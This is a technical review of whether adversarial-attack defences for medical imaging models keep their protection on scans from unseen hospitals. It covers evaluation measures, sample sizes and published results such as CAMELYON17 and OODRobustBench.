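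Research on everyday photographs suggests that adversarial training can also make networks cope less well with new kinds of images. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) compares 20 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that show objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles. The adversarially trained networks lost a larger share of their original accuracy, but only where the new photographs broke a misleading link, such as one between an object and its usual background. The paper's explanation is that adversarial training makes networks rely more on such links.

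The two results are compatible because a robust feature isn't necessarily medical. Blur and noise leave large features in place, whether anatomical or irrelevant. An attack that can change each pixel by at most 4 grey levels can't erase a bright marker in the corner of an X-ray, so adversarial training doesn't discourage a model from using the marker. Bender and colleagues found that when the machine used correlated perfectly with disease, their models concentrated on a large but misleading clue, an arc-shaped noise pattern produced by the equipment.

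Adversarial training may therefore help with ordinary accuracy at a hospital whose images differ mainly in noise, sharpness or compression. It could do harm if the source data contained a large feature that identified the machine or hospital and happened to correlate with the disease. Neither paper measured robust accuracy after a shift.

### Denoising with the wrong filter

Dietrich and McShannon's denoising filter starts with a Gaussian blur of width σ = 1 pixel. A blur weakens fine patterns more than coarse ones. For a pattern that repeats every p pixels, the share of its strength that gets through is

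exp(−2π²σ²/p²)

With σ = 1, the filter keeps 29% of the strength of a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels and 73% of one that repeats every 8 pixels. Speckle tends to become coarser as the probe's frequency falls, and halving the frequency can roughly double the grain size. An attack that imitates the local speckle would then be coarser too, so much more of it would pass through the filter. Shrinking the images by a smaller factor would have the same effect.

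The blurring filter's effect varies widely even at one hospital, as the frequency attack from the thyroid study shows. The attack disturbed patterns within a band whose lower limit was between 5 and 38 repeats across the image and whose upper limit was between 38 and 102. On images 256 pixels wide, the filter lets through 99% of a pattern with 5 repeats, 65% of one with 38 and 4% of one with 102. An attack aimed at another machine's tissue texture will mostly survive the filter if that texture is coarse, with repeats near the low end of this range.

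A fixed smoothing filter may also wipe out small details that the model needs if the new hospital's machine already smooths its pictures. Averaging over randomised copies has a similar weakness, because Dietrich and McShannon also set the range of blurring and rescaling in advance.

### Certificates that stay valid but shrink

Randomised smoothing is less exposed to this problem in one respect. Its proof does not depend on where an image came from, so a certificate for a scan from an unseen hospital is as valid as one for a scan from the source hospital.

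However, the certified radius may be smaller for a scan from an unfamiliar scanner. With two possible answers, the formula given earlier reduces to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁), where p₁ is the probability of the more frequent answer. If σ is 0.5 and the classifier gives the correct answer for 95% of the noisy copies of a source scan, the radius is 0.82. If the share drops to 75% for a scan from the unfamiliar scanner, the radius falls to 0.34. An attack of size 0.5, which could not change the answer for the source scan, might change it for the new one.

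An unfamiliar scanner can also make stable but wrong answers more common. If it causes the classifier to label 95% of a healthy scan's noisy copies "diseased", the method certifies that wrong label with the same radius of 0.82. A tester who reports only the average radius would miss this, so the measure to use is the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified.

Extra grain in the new hospital's images may be less likely to affect the answers than changes in contrast, colour or anatomy. The variances of independent noise sources add, so scanner noise of σ = 0.1 raises existing noise of σ = 0.5 to only about 0.51. In tests on general images, Alhamoud and colleagues found that certified robustness carried over to unseen kinds of image.

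### Detectors with a fixed threshold

A detector's alarm threshold, set on source data, produces different error rates at another hospital if normal images score differently there.

In an invented example, the scores of clean scans at the source hospital follow a bell curve. The scores of attacked scans have the same spread but average three standard deviations higher. The developer accepts false alarms on 5% of clean scans, so the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the clean average. At the new hospital, the scores of clean and attacked scans all shift by the same amount.

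| Scores at the new hospital | False alarms per 200 clean scans | Attacked scans detected |
|---|---|---|
| Same as at the source | 10 | 91% |
| One standard deviation higher | 52 | 99% |
| One standard deviation lower | About 1 | 64% |

An upward shift raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 26%. Staff would notice this quickly, and they might switch the detector off or stop reading its warnings. A downward shift is harder to spot because the detector raises very few alarms, which may look like good performance, while it misses about a third of the attacks.

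The hospital can correct for such a shift by collecting scores from its own clean scans and resetting the threshold to give 5% false alarms. Detection then returns to 91%. Resetting the threshold isn't enough if attacked scans at the new hospital score only two standard deviations above clean ones, because detection would fall to 64% at the same false alarm rate. To find out which problem it has, the hospital needs scores for attacked scans as well as clean ones.

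Scores vary between machines, though the evidence comes from diagnostic models, not attack detectors. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, the best threshold for flagging a mammogram was 16 on Philips machines, 30 on GE and 37 on Siemens. Using separate thresholds reduced the share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7% without significantly changing the cancer detection rate. *Deep learning for predicting future lesion emergence in high-risk breast MRI screening* describes an anomaly score that compares a woman's scans from different visits. A substantial portion of the false positives came from comparisons with scans taken when the hospital used a different scanner and protocol.

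*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* describes one possible correction, which stretches and compresses the new site's scores until their distribution matches the reference site's. The method was designed for diagnostic scores, but a hospital could try it on a detector's scores. The hospital would need a batch of scans that nobody had tampered with. The correction could also hide real differences, because a hospital with unusual patients may have unusual scores for good reason.

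### The attack depends on the equipment too

In practice, the attack may suit one hospital better than the other, although the discussion so far has assumed that it suits both equally. For instance, the speckle attack from the thyroid study might do little damage, even without a defence, on a machine whose software suppresses speckle.

Suppose that an attack lowers an undefended model's accuracy from 90% to 20% at the source hospital, and a defence raises it back to 60%. At a new hospital, the same attack lowers the undefended model's accuracy only to 60%, and the defence raises it to 65%. The defended model has higher robust accuracy at the new hospital than at the source, but the defence added only 5 points there, compared with 40 at the source, because the attack was weaker.

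Attacks prepared on a substitute model are especially likely to vary in strength. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) split each of three public datasets into halves by patient. They trained the target model on one half and a substitute of the same design on either the same half or the other. For tissue slides, attacks lowered the target's AUC from 0.87 to 0.41 when the substitute was trained on the same half, but only to 0.67 when it was trained on the other. The gap was smaller for chest X-rays, where the AUC fell to 0.48 with the same half and 0.56 with the other. Both halves came from the same source, so a substitute trained at a different hospital might produce even weaker attacks.

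Attacks with the same budget can also be more visible in some images than in others. Bortsova and colleagues found that a change of about 2.5 grey levels out of 255 was faintly visible in chest X-rays but almost imperceptible in retinal photographs and tissue slides. They judged this by eye, without a blinded test by medical experts. Visibility could also differ between two hospitals' images of the same type, because a perturbation is easier to see in a smooth image than in a grainy one.

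In CT, the meaning of ε also depends on how scans are converted to image files. Software maps a chosen range of tissue densities, measured in Hounsfield units, to 256 grey levels. A change of 4 grey levels equals about 6 units with a range of 400 units, which suits soft tissue, and about 24 with a range of 1,500, which suits the lungs. If two sites use these different ranges, a tester who sets ε = 4/255 at both lets an attacker change the underlying scan nearly four times as much at one site as at the other.

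## How can loss of protection be told apart from ordinary loss of accuracy?

Most tests of defences report robust accuracy, but a fall in robust accuracy at a new hospital doesn't show that the defence has got worse. A model that misreads more of the hospital's untouched scans will misread more of the attacked ones too, even if the defence works as before. *RobustBlack* (2024), which tests black-box attacks on defended models, notes that a model's initial performance affects its robust accuracy as much as its intrinsic robustness does.

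### The measures and a worked example

A tester needs four accuracies from each site: with and without the defence, on clean images and under attack. The other measures follow from these:

- Conditional robust accuracy = defended accuracy under attack ÷ defended clean accuracy
- Gain from the defence = defended accuracy under attack − undefended accuracy under attack
- Clean cost = undefended clean accuracy − defended clean accuracy
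- Retained gain = gain at the unseen hospital ÷ gain at the source hospital

Here is an invented case:

| | Source hospital | Unseen hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, clean | 92% | 84% |
| Undefended, under attack | 10% | 6% |
| Defended, clean | 90% | 80% |
| Defended, under attack (robust accuracy) | 70% | 44% |
| Conditional robust accuracy | 78% | 55% |
| Gain from the defence | 60 points | 38 points |
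| Clean cost | 2 points | 4 points |

Robust accuracy fell by 26 points, from 70% to 44%. If the defence had still preserved 78% of the correct answers, robust accuracy at the unseen hospital would have been 62% (78% of its 80% clean accuracy), a fall of only 8 points. Loss of protection accounts for the other 18 points, or about 21 if one subtracts its effect first. A team that saw only the drop in robust accuracy couldn't distinguish this case from one in which clean accuracy fell to 57% and the defence still preserved 78% of the correct answers.

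The retained gain is 38 ÷ 60, or 63%. Ordinary accuracy also affects this figure slightly. With robust accuracy of 62%, the gain would have been 56 points and the retained gain 94%, so 63% should be compared with 94% rather than 100%.

Both accuracies used to calculate the gain must come from the same attack protocol, with the same budget, the same number of steps or queries, and a new attack generated against each version of the model. Attack images made against the undefended model, as in the thyroid study, make the defence look more effective than it is.

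The loss of accuracy on clean images also needs to be measured against a fair baseline. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that robust models for ImageNet photographs were on average 17.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model, but only 9.5 points less accurate than the median one. For a hospital, the sensible comparison is with the same network without the defence.

### Counting the right images

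Conditional robust accuracy equals robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy only if the tester counts an image as robust when the model is right both before and after the attack. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) defines the measures this way. An attack on an image that the model already misreads can produce the right answer by accident, and counting these cases would inflate the result. The simplest precaution is to attack only images the model classifies correctly and count the rest as failures, as in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026).

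That paper also defines the attack success rate as the share of initially correct images that the attack turns wrong, which is 100% minus the conditional robust accuracy. Other papers use the same name for a different measure. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks on seven networks with four medical datasets and counted every wrong answer after an attack as a success, including those on images the model had already misread before the attack. The networks were trained on everyday photographs and not fine-tuned on medical images, so they were probably wrong about many images before any attack. One family of networks had white-box success rates of at least 99.5% on every dataset, but it's impossible to tell how many of those errors the attacks caused.

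Curl and colleagues conclude that an attack's success rate is inadequate on its own, partly because it hardly correlates with how much the attack changes the image. This weak correlation may partly result from how they count successes, because an image that the model would misread even without the attack counts as a success however small the change.

Results on everyday pictures show how much the measures can add. Alhamoud and colleagues adversarially trained models on four collections of such pictures, then tested them with AutoAttack on a kind of picture left out of training. The table shows two of the four collections. Its last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

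| Collection | Clean accuracy, source → unseen | Robust accuracy, source → unseen | Conditional robust accuracy, source → unseen | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 93% → 75% | 76% → 57% | 82% → 75% | 76% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 72% → 28% | 53% → 4% | 74% → 14% | 7% |

On PACS, robust accuracy fell by 19 points, mostly because of ordinary loss of accuracy, and the defence still preserved three quarters of the correct answers. On TerraIncognita, the model lost most of its accuracy, and the defence also failed on most of the images the model still got right.

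Conditional robust accuracy also has weaknesses. A model that classifies 50% of scans correctly without an attack and 45% under attack scores 90%, above the 78% in the invented case, because it gets only the easiest scans right. A change in the patient mix can also shift the figure. Suppose a defence preserves 40% of correct answers on diseased patients and 90% on healthy ones at every hospital. If 20% of the correctly classified patients are diseased, the overall figure is 80%. If half are diseased, it is 65%, although the defence is no worse. Testers should therefore calculate conditional robust accuracy separately for diseased and healthy patients.

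Another approach is to compare a defence with other defences. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 models on everyday images in *OODRobustBench* and fitted straight lines that predict robust accuracy on shifted images from robust accuracy on familiar ones. They call a model's distance above or below the line its effective robustness. For natural shifts in the CIFAR-10 photographs, the predicted robust accuracy is 0.64 times the robust accuracy on familiar images, minus 6.3, so a model with 70% on familiar images should reach about 38.5% on shifted ones. A model that reached 44% would have done better than expected despite losing 26 points. The method can therefore show whether a defence transfers better than its rivals, but it can't show whether the loss is acceptable. A medical version would need many defended models, all tested at the same hospitals.

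### Outlines, alarms and certificates

A segmentation model, which outlines a structure, is rarely just right or wrong. The equivalent measure is the recovered share of the Dice score that the attack removed:

recovered Dice = (defended Dice under attack − undefended Dice under attack) ÷ (undefended clean Dice − undefended Dice under attack)

Dietrich and McShannon used this formula to calculate the recovered shares given earlier, such as 36% for denoising under the speckle attack. Because the clean score comes from the same hospital, the measure accounts for ordinary loss of accuracy there. The retained gain is calculated as before, but in Dice points instead of percentage points.

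For a detector, the tester reports the false alarm rate on clean scans and the detection rate on attacked ones, both at the threshold locked on source data. Both rates are needed because they can rise or fall together when the scores shift, as in the earlier threshold example. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, suggests plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate across thresholds. If the curves match at the two hospitals but the rates at the locked threshold differ, the difference comes from the threshold. A lower curve at the unseen hospital means that the detector separates attacked scans from clean ones less well there. The detection rate should cover only attacks that changed a correct answer, since missing a harmless attack matters much less.

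For randomised smoothing, the measure is certified accuracy at a radius R, the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least R. Dividing it by the smoothed model's clean accuracy gives the share of correctly classified images that are also certified at that radius. In the ImageNet results described earlier, this share is 73% (49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, divided by 67% clean accuracy). Croce and colleagues point out that certificates give a lower bound on true robust accuracy, often far below the true value, while attacks give an upper bound. If a smoothed model has 30% certified accuracy and 44% accuracy under an attack of the same size and type, its true robust accuracy is between 30% and 44%.

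The noise level must also stay fixed. Alhamoud and colleagues plot the best certified accuracy at each radius across all the noise levels they tried, and give the separate results in an appendix. This shows what the method can achieve, but an installed product has one noise level, set before the product is used on the new hospital's scans.

### When ratios mislead

The share of lost accuracy that a defence recovers is its gain divided by the loss from the attack, so it is unstable when that loss is small. In the thyroid study, the frequency attack lowered the Dice score by only 0.11, and the interval for the gain from denoising runs from −0.03 to +0.05. The recovered share of 21% could therefore be anywhere from −27% to 45%, even if the 0.11 were exact. The result also depends on the score used. Denoising recovered 88% of the loss in recall, the fraction of the true nodule that the model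 finds, because the model drew larger outlines.

Retained gain is even less reliable because both gains are uncertain. Suppose a defence adds 6 points at the source hospital and 4 at the unseen one, each with a margin of error of 4 points. The measured retained gain is 67%, but the margins of error allow true gains of 10 and 0, which would make it 0%, or 2 and 8, which would make it 400%. It's better not to calculate the ratio unless the source gain is several times its margin of error.

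A ratio and a difference can also rank the same models in opposite orders. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) divides performance on unfamiliar data by performance on familiar data, while Li and colleagues subtract and conclude that the most robust models lose the most under a shift. In their data, the top CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy fell from 71% to 44% on shifted images, and a much weaker model's fell from 43% to 25%. The top model lost more points (26 compared with 18) but kept a larger share of its robust accuracy (63% compared with 59%). It was still far more robust on the shifted images, which is what a hospital would care about. A tester should publish the four accuracies from each site alongside any ratio.

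### How many images each hospital needs

To estimate an accuracy p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

images. For p = 60% and a margin of 5 points, n is about 370. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so a margin of 2.5 points takes about 1,500 images. Conditional robust accuracy needs more because only correctly classified images count. With 80% clean accuracy, a tester needs about 460 images to get 370 correct ones.

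With 370 images from each hospital in the invented case, the 95% interval for the retained gain would be roughly 54% to 73%. This assumes that each patient contributes one image and that the defence never turns a correct answer into a wrong one under attack.

The formula breaks down near 0% and 100%, where undefended models under attack often end up. If a model gets none of 200 attacked scans right, the formula gives a margin of zero, while the Clopper-Pearson method gives a range from 0% to 1.8%. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) lists this method among several for proportions. The researchers tested interval methods on 24 medical imaging tasks and found that a reliable interval needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases. Scores that give every disease equal weight needed more cases than scores that pool all the cases together.

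Medical imaging papers often do not report this uncertainty. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) examined all 221 segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference in the field. More than half did not assess variability, and only one gave confidence intervals.

Several images of one patient also count for less than the same number of images from different patients, because the model tends to succeed or fail on all of them together. The design effect measures the loss:

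design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of images per patient, and ICC is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if a patient's images are no more alike than any others and 1 if they all give the same result. The effective sample size is the number of images divided by the design effect. If 370 images come from 74 patients, with five each and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the effective sample is about 123 images and the margin grows from 5 points to almost 9. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that at an ICC of 1, measuring more than one member of each cluster has no advantage.

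The problem is extreme in video. Dietrich and McShannon's test set had 2,788 ultrasound frames but only 31 nodules, or about 90 frames per nodule. With an ICC of 0.5, those frames would provide about as much information as 61 independent images. Dietrich and McShannon sensibly compared the defences on one attacked image per nodule.

Some public datasets don't record which images belong to the same patient. *Resource allocation under uncertainty and equity constraints in Parkinson’s disease care* handles the same problem in hospital admission records by trying a range of values for m and the ICC and noting when each result stops being statistically significant. Testers of defences could do the same with these image datasets.

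Comparing two defences takes fewer images if both are tested on attacked versions of the same ones. Suppose defence A is right on 60% of 370 attacked images and defence B on 55%. If each defence was tested on a different set of 370 images, the margin of error on the 5-point difference would be about 7 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Now suppose both were tested on the same images, and only A was right on 8% of them and only B on 3%. The images on which they agree don't affect the difference, the margin of error falls to about 3.3 points, and A is clearly better. Reporting only averages makes mistakes more likely. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) estimates that 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers in its sample had a more than 5% risk of falsely claiming to outperform earlier methods.

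### Which errors matter to patients

All the accuracy measures so far treat a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose 1,000 mammograms include 10 cancers, and an attack hides 8 of them. Accuracy falls by only 0.8 points, the same as for 8 false alarms. Testers should report sensitivity under attack, the share of diseased patients whom the model still identifies. Measuring sensitivity takes many more scans, because estimating a sensitivity of 60% to within 5 points requires about 370 cancers, or 37,000 unselected mammograms at this rate. Testers usually solve this by adding cancer cases to the test set and reporting results separately for patients with and without cancer.

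Choosing between two defences requires deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer. Suppose that under attack, per 1,000 scans, defence A leaves 2 missed cancers and 60 false alarms, while defence B leaves 5 missed cancers and 20 false alarms. B has the higher accuracy, 97.5% compared with 93.8%, but A is better if one missed cancer is worse than about 13 false alarms. Clinicians should set that number before they see the results, and they may well disagree. Researchers can judge whether protection transfers without agreeing on the number if they report separate figures for diseased and healthy patients.

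Ghamizi and colleagues show that the choice of measure can change which chest X-ray model appears most robust. They attacked six models on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). When they considered only the most probable disease, the model trained on NIH data was the most robust, with 14%. When they considered the three most probable diseases, a model trained on a different collection came first, with 35% compared with 21% for the NIH model. They also propose a risk score, which rises when an attack pushes the model towards diseases that rarely occur together with its original answer, and report that none of the usual measures correlated with it. The score is only a rough measure of harm, because confusing two diseases that often occur together can still lead to the wrong treatment.

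Averages can hide important errors in segmentation too. In the thyroid study, denoising improved the average Dice score under the speckle attack, but the typical size of the largest boundary errors rose from 48 to 50 pixels. On clean images, it rose from 33 to 41. These distances varied a lot between nodules, so the 2-pixel rise may be chance, but there is no sign that the filter reduced the largest errors. Someone using the outline to measure a nodule's growth might care more about those errors than about the Dice score.

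Whether a defence is worth using also depends on how often attacks happen. In the invented case, the defence lowers accuracy at the unseen hospital by 4 points on clean scans and raises it by 38 points on attacked ones. If all errors are equally harmful, the defence reduces total harm there only when attackers tamper with more than about 10% of scans, compared with 3% at the source hospital. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that an error chosen by an attacker can do more or less harm than a random one. If it does ten times as much harm, the threshold at the unseen hospital falls to about 1% of scans.

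## What has been found when defences met data from an unseen hospital?

Alhamoud and colleagues attacked defended models that detect tumours in microscope images of tissue, using images from the hospitals that supplied the training data and from a hospital that did not. They also ran tests on four collections of everyday pictures, and Li and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on photographs. The two teams measured similar losses but describe their findings in almost opposite terms.

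### Tumour detection at a fifth hospital

CAMELYON17 is a public collection of images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals. Each image is a small crop from a microscope slide, and the model predicts whether it contains a tumour. Alhamoud and colleagues trained on images from four of the hospitals and tested on the fifth. They chose the final version of each model using held-out images from the four source hospitals, so data from the fifth did not affect the choice.

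They compared three networks of the same design. One had ordinary training. Another had adversarial training with PGD, in which clean and attacked images counted equally. The third used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that minimises the average over the training images of

L(f(x), y) + β × max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first term is the usual error on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the model's outputs for the clean and the attacked image, even when its output for the clean image is wrong. The weight β was 3. The budget was 2/255 in training and testing.

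The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary training | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source hospitals, clean | 97.5% | 95.3% | 93.6% |
| Source hospitals, under AutoAttack | 0.4% | 83.3% | 85.9% |
| Unseen hospital, clean | 93.6% | 91.4% | 90.5% |
| Unseen hospital, under AutoAttack | 0.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |
| Conditional robust accuracy, source hospitals | – | 87% | 92% |
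| Conditional robust accuracy, unseen hospital | – | 67% | 75% |
| Retained gain | – | 74% | 79% |

Of every 1,000 attacked images from the unseen hospital, the undefended model classified 1 correctly, the PGD-trained model 610 and the TRADES model 676. If all errors are equally harmful, PGD training reduces total errors at that hospital once attackers tamper with more than about 3.4% of images, compared with 2.6% at the source hospitals.

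Both defences were also weaker at the unseen hospital. AutoAttack overturned 13% of the PGD-trained model's correct answers at the source hospitals and 33% at the unseen one. For TRADES, the share rose from 8% to 25%.

Ordinary external validation would have missed nearly all of this, because it measures only clean accuracy, which fell by just 4 points for the PGD-trained model. The model's robust accuracy fell by 22 points. If the defence had still preserved 87% of correct answers under attack, robust accuracy would have fallen by about 3 points, so the other 19 points are due to lost protection.

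AutoAttack reduced the undefended model's accuracy to almost zero at both kinds of site, so a weaker attack at the unseen hospital can't have made the defences look better than they were. The attack could still have been somewhat stronger there, since an accuracy so close to zero could hardly fall further.

Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that clean accuracy held up because the differences between hospitals resemble the pixel changes used in adversarial training. Their results give little support for this explanation, because the undefended model, which had no such training, also lost 4 points of clean accuracy at the unseen hospital.

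### How certain are these figures?

Alhamoud and colleagues say the ± value beside each average in their tests on everyday pictures is the standard deviation over four training runs with different random seeds, and the medical test follows the same setup. For the PGD-trained model under AutoAttack, this value is 1.8 points at the source hospitals and 4.5 at the unseen one. Chance in training therefore can't explain a 22-point fall, but it might explain much of TRADES's 6.5-point lead over PGD training at the unseen hospital.

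The number of attacked images was probably small. All six accuracies under attack at the unseen hospital match multiples of 1/1,024 after rounding, which is what four runs of 256 images each would produce. A single run of 256 images with an accuracy of 61% has a margin of error of about 6 points, or more if many of the crops come from the same patient.

A small sample may also explain why the TRADES model scored slightly higher at the unseen hospital under AutoAttack (67.6%) than under plain PGD (66.3%), even though AutoAttack is normally the harder test. The PGD figure has a spread of 7.7 points, so the difference means little.

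None of these margins covers the variation between hospitals. Alhamoud and colleagues report results for one unseen hospital, which they don't name. They could have got five estimates from the same collection by leaving out each of the five hospitals in turn.

Results from one test site can mislead even when the next site is only slightly different. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), who are not the *OODRobustBench* team, show this for ordinary accuracy in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*. They trained networks on handwritten digits that were clean or very slightly noisy, then tested them on ten levels of noise. Among small networks with ordinary training, the models that did best at level 4 scored 78% there, 48% at level 5 and 27% at level 6. A much larger network fell from 97% to 84% and then 55%. They ran no attacks, so it's unclear whether protection against attacks would drop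 as suddenly. Still, the 61% from CAMELYON17 is a poor guide to a hospital whose slides are a little less like the training slides.

### Certificates at the unseen hospital

Alhamoud and colleagues also tested randomised smoothing, estimating each certificate from 100,000 noisy copies of an image. On PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, the average certified radius was only about 6% smaller for the unseen kind of picture. On CAMELYON17, they report a drop in certified accuracy four times as large as on PACS and call it concerning. If both figures refer to the same measure, certified protection fell by roughly a quarter at the unseen hospital.

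They attribute the good result on PACS to a learned tolerance of noise that carries over to new kinds of picture. When they added Gaussian noise with a strength of 0.5 to the test pictures, a model trained without noise correctly classified 24% of the source pictures and 21% of the unseen kind. A model trained with noise correctly classified 86% and 69%.

A related method certifies a model against geometric changes, such as shifting, scaling or rotating the image. Some of the protection against scaling carried over to the unseen hospital. Protection against rotation carried over almost completely, which Alhamoud and colleagues attribute to tissue crops looking much the same in any orientation. That is true at every hospital, so moving to a new one was unlikely to weaken this protection much. The same result is less certain for chest X-rays, which have a fixed orientation.

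### The same test on everyday pictures

The table compares the medical result with those from the four everyday collections. All are for PGD training with a budget of 2/255, tested on an unseen kind of picture. The last two columns are again calculated from the published averages.

| Collection | Fall in clean accuracy | Conditional robust accuracy, source → unseen | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
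| VLCS (photographs from several datasets) | 11 points | 74% → 68% | 80% |
| PACS | 18 points | 82% → 75% | 76% |
| CAMELYON17 | 4 points | 87% → 67% | 74% |
| OfficeHome (office and household objects) | 20 points | 73% → 65% | 65% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 44 points | 74% → 14% | 7% |

CAMELYON17 ranks in the middle on retained gain, but it had the smallest fall in clean accuracy and the second-largest fall in conditional robust accuracy. Robust accuracy fell by about 20 points on both CAMELYON17 and PACS, mostly because of lost protection on CAMELYON17 and lower clean accuracy on PACS. A model that is accurate on a new hospital's clean images may therefore have lost much of its protection there. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers.

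TRADES hardly helped on TerraIncognita, where the unseen pictures come from a camera at a new location. The animals are the same, but the background, angle and lighting differ. In that respect, moving to a new hospital is more like this change than like switching from photographs to sketches. Conditional robust accuracy with TRADES fell from 84% to 22%, and even the undefended model's clean accuracy fell from 87% to 44%. Perhaps many of the images that the models still classified correctly were close to a decision boundary, but Alhamoud and colleagues didn't test this.

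A larger budget also made transfer slightly worse on the other three everyday collections. When Alhamoud and colleagues doubled the budget to 4/255 in training and testing, the transfer loss on PACS grew from 7 points to 9, with conditional robust accuracy falling from 73% to 64%. They give no result for CAMELYON17 at 4/255, a budget that other medical tests use.

A hospital may not be able to predict how well a defence will transfer by measuring how much its images differ from the source images. Alhamoud and colleagues tested this on PACS with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a standard network extracts from two sets of images. A higher FID means that the sets look less alike. Photographs had the highest FID from the other kinds of picture, at 34.3, yet certified protection transferred best to them. For shifted images, the average certified radius was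 slightly larger on the unseen photographs than on the source pictures.

Results from four kinds of image show that a low FID is no substitute for testing attacks on the new hospital's images, but four are too few to prove that visual similarity never predicts transfer. Alhamoud and colleagues call for a better measure of similarity.

### What 706 models show about photographs

In *OODRobustBench*, Li and colleagues tested their 706 models on 23 changes to the images and 6 changes to the attack. Eight of the image changes are natural, such as new photographs of the same objects. The other 15 are artificial and cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects, each at five strengths. The changes to the attack include a larger budget, colour changes and slight spatial distortions that the models didn't train against.

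The table gives the average loss of robust accuracy, in percentage points, and a predicted ceiling. The ceiling comes from extending the fitted line to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy on familiar images and attacks.

| Models and attack limit | Average loss, changed images | Average loss, changed attacks | Ceiling, changed images | Ceiling, changed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on each pixel | 18 | 18 | 66% | 52% |
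| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit | 20 | 42 | 71% | 35% |
| ImageNet, limit on each pixel | 27 | 22 | 43% | 52% |

These losses combine loss of protection with ordinary loss of accuracy. The two can be separated for the top CIFAR-10 model, whose robust accuracy fell from 71% to 44% on changed images. Its clean accuracy fell from 93% to 76%, so its conditional robust accuracy (robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy) fell from 76% to 58%. About half of the fall in robust accuracy is therefore loss of protection.

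Robust accuracy on changed images rises linearly with robust accuracy on familiar ones, and for most image changes this relation explains more than 90% of the variation between models. A developer who improves robust accuracy on familiar images can therefore usually expect some improvement on unfamiliar ones. Alhamoud and colleagues found the same pattern with far fewer models. But for ImageNet photographs with artificial fog, a gain of 10 points on familiar images brings a gain of only about 1 point on foggy ones.

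The exceptions are more worrying for medicine, because the relation is weaker for fog, noise and contrast, and the last two are among the main ways scanners differ. One defended model lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average of 9. In the overall ranking of CIFAR-10 models, it fell from 22nd on familiar data to 57th on changed images and attacks. A ranking of medical defences at a source hospital could be just as misleading if the next hospital uses a lower CT dose, which makes images noisier.

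Li and colleagues also tested two leading methods for keeping ordinary accuracy high on corrupted images. The resulting models classified 80% and 84% of these images correctly, but almost none under attack. Making a medical model work well on many scanners is therefore unlikely to protect it from attack unless its training also includes attacked images.

Li and colleagues measured how often pairs of defended models gave the same answer to attacked images. Agreement on familiar images predicted agreement on changed ones almost perfectly, and measuring agreement requires no labels on the changed images. They conclude that an existing method for estimating ordinary accuracy from such agreement should also work for robust accuracy. The method could be useful to a hospital that has few labelled scans, but it would need several defended models for the same diagnosis.

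These percentages don't apply directly to hospitals, because Li and colleagues used no medical images. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and snow and fog have no clear medical counterpart. They also trained each model on data from a single source, while the CAMELYON17 models were trained on data from four hospitals. Training on several hospitals might make protection transfer better, but neither paper isolates that effect.

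The lines and ceilings would need to be refitted on medical data. The general direction is more likely to carry over, since CAMELYON17 also shows a large loss that isn't visible in clean accuracy.

### Chest X-rays from another institution

A test on data from another institution does not show that robustness transfers if it measures only clean accuracy. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 191,027 chest X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection and tested them on 22,433 X-rays from the NIH collection.

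Batch normalisation rescales the signals between a network's layers, usually with one set of parameters for both clean and attacked images. In their version of adversarial training, Han and colleagues gave each type of image its own set (dual batch normalisation) and shared the rest of the network. They aimed to avoid the loss of accuracy on clean images that adversarial training usually causes.

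On the NIH images, the network's AUC was close to that of an ordinary network, though slightly lower for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse. It also did better than a network with ordinary adversarial training.

Han and colleagues describe no attack on the NIH images. Their attack experiment used the CheXpert models, and for the external test they report only the AUC for each disease. They conclude that "robust models can generalize well on external datasets". This is fair if "robust" refers to how the models were trained, but it isn't evidence that the models still resist attacks on images from another hospital.

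Dual batch normalisation would also complicate a version of the test that used attacked images. Han and colleagues found that switching between its two sets of parameters greatly changes how the loss responds to small changes in the image. The set for clean images preserves accuracy, while the one for attacked images provides robustness. A hospital doesn't know which scans someone has altered, so it can't choose the right set for each one. Testers should choose one set in advance and use it to measure both clean and robust accuracy. Otherwise they could report the clean accuracy of one set with the robustness of the other, a combination that no hospital could achieve.

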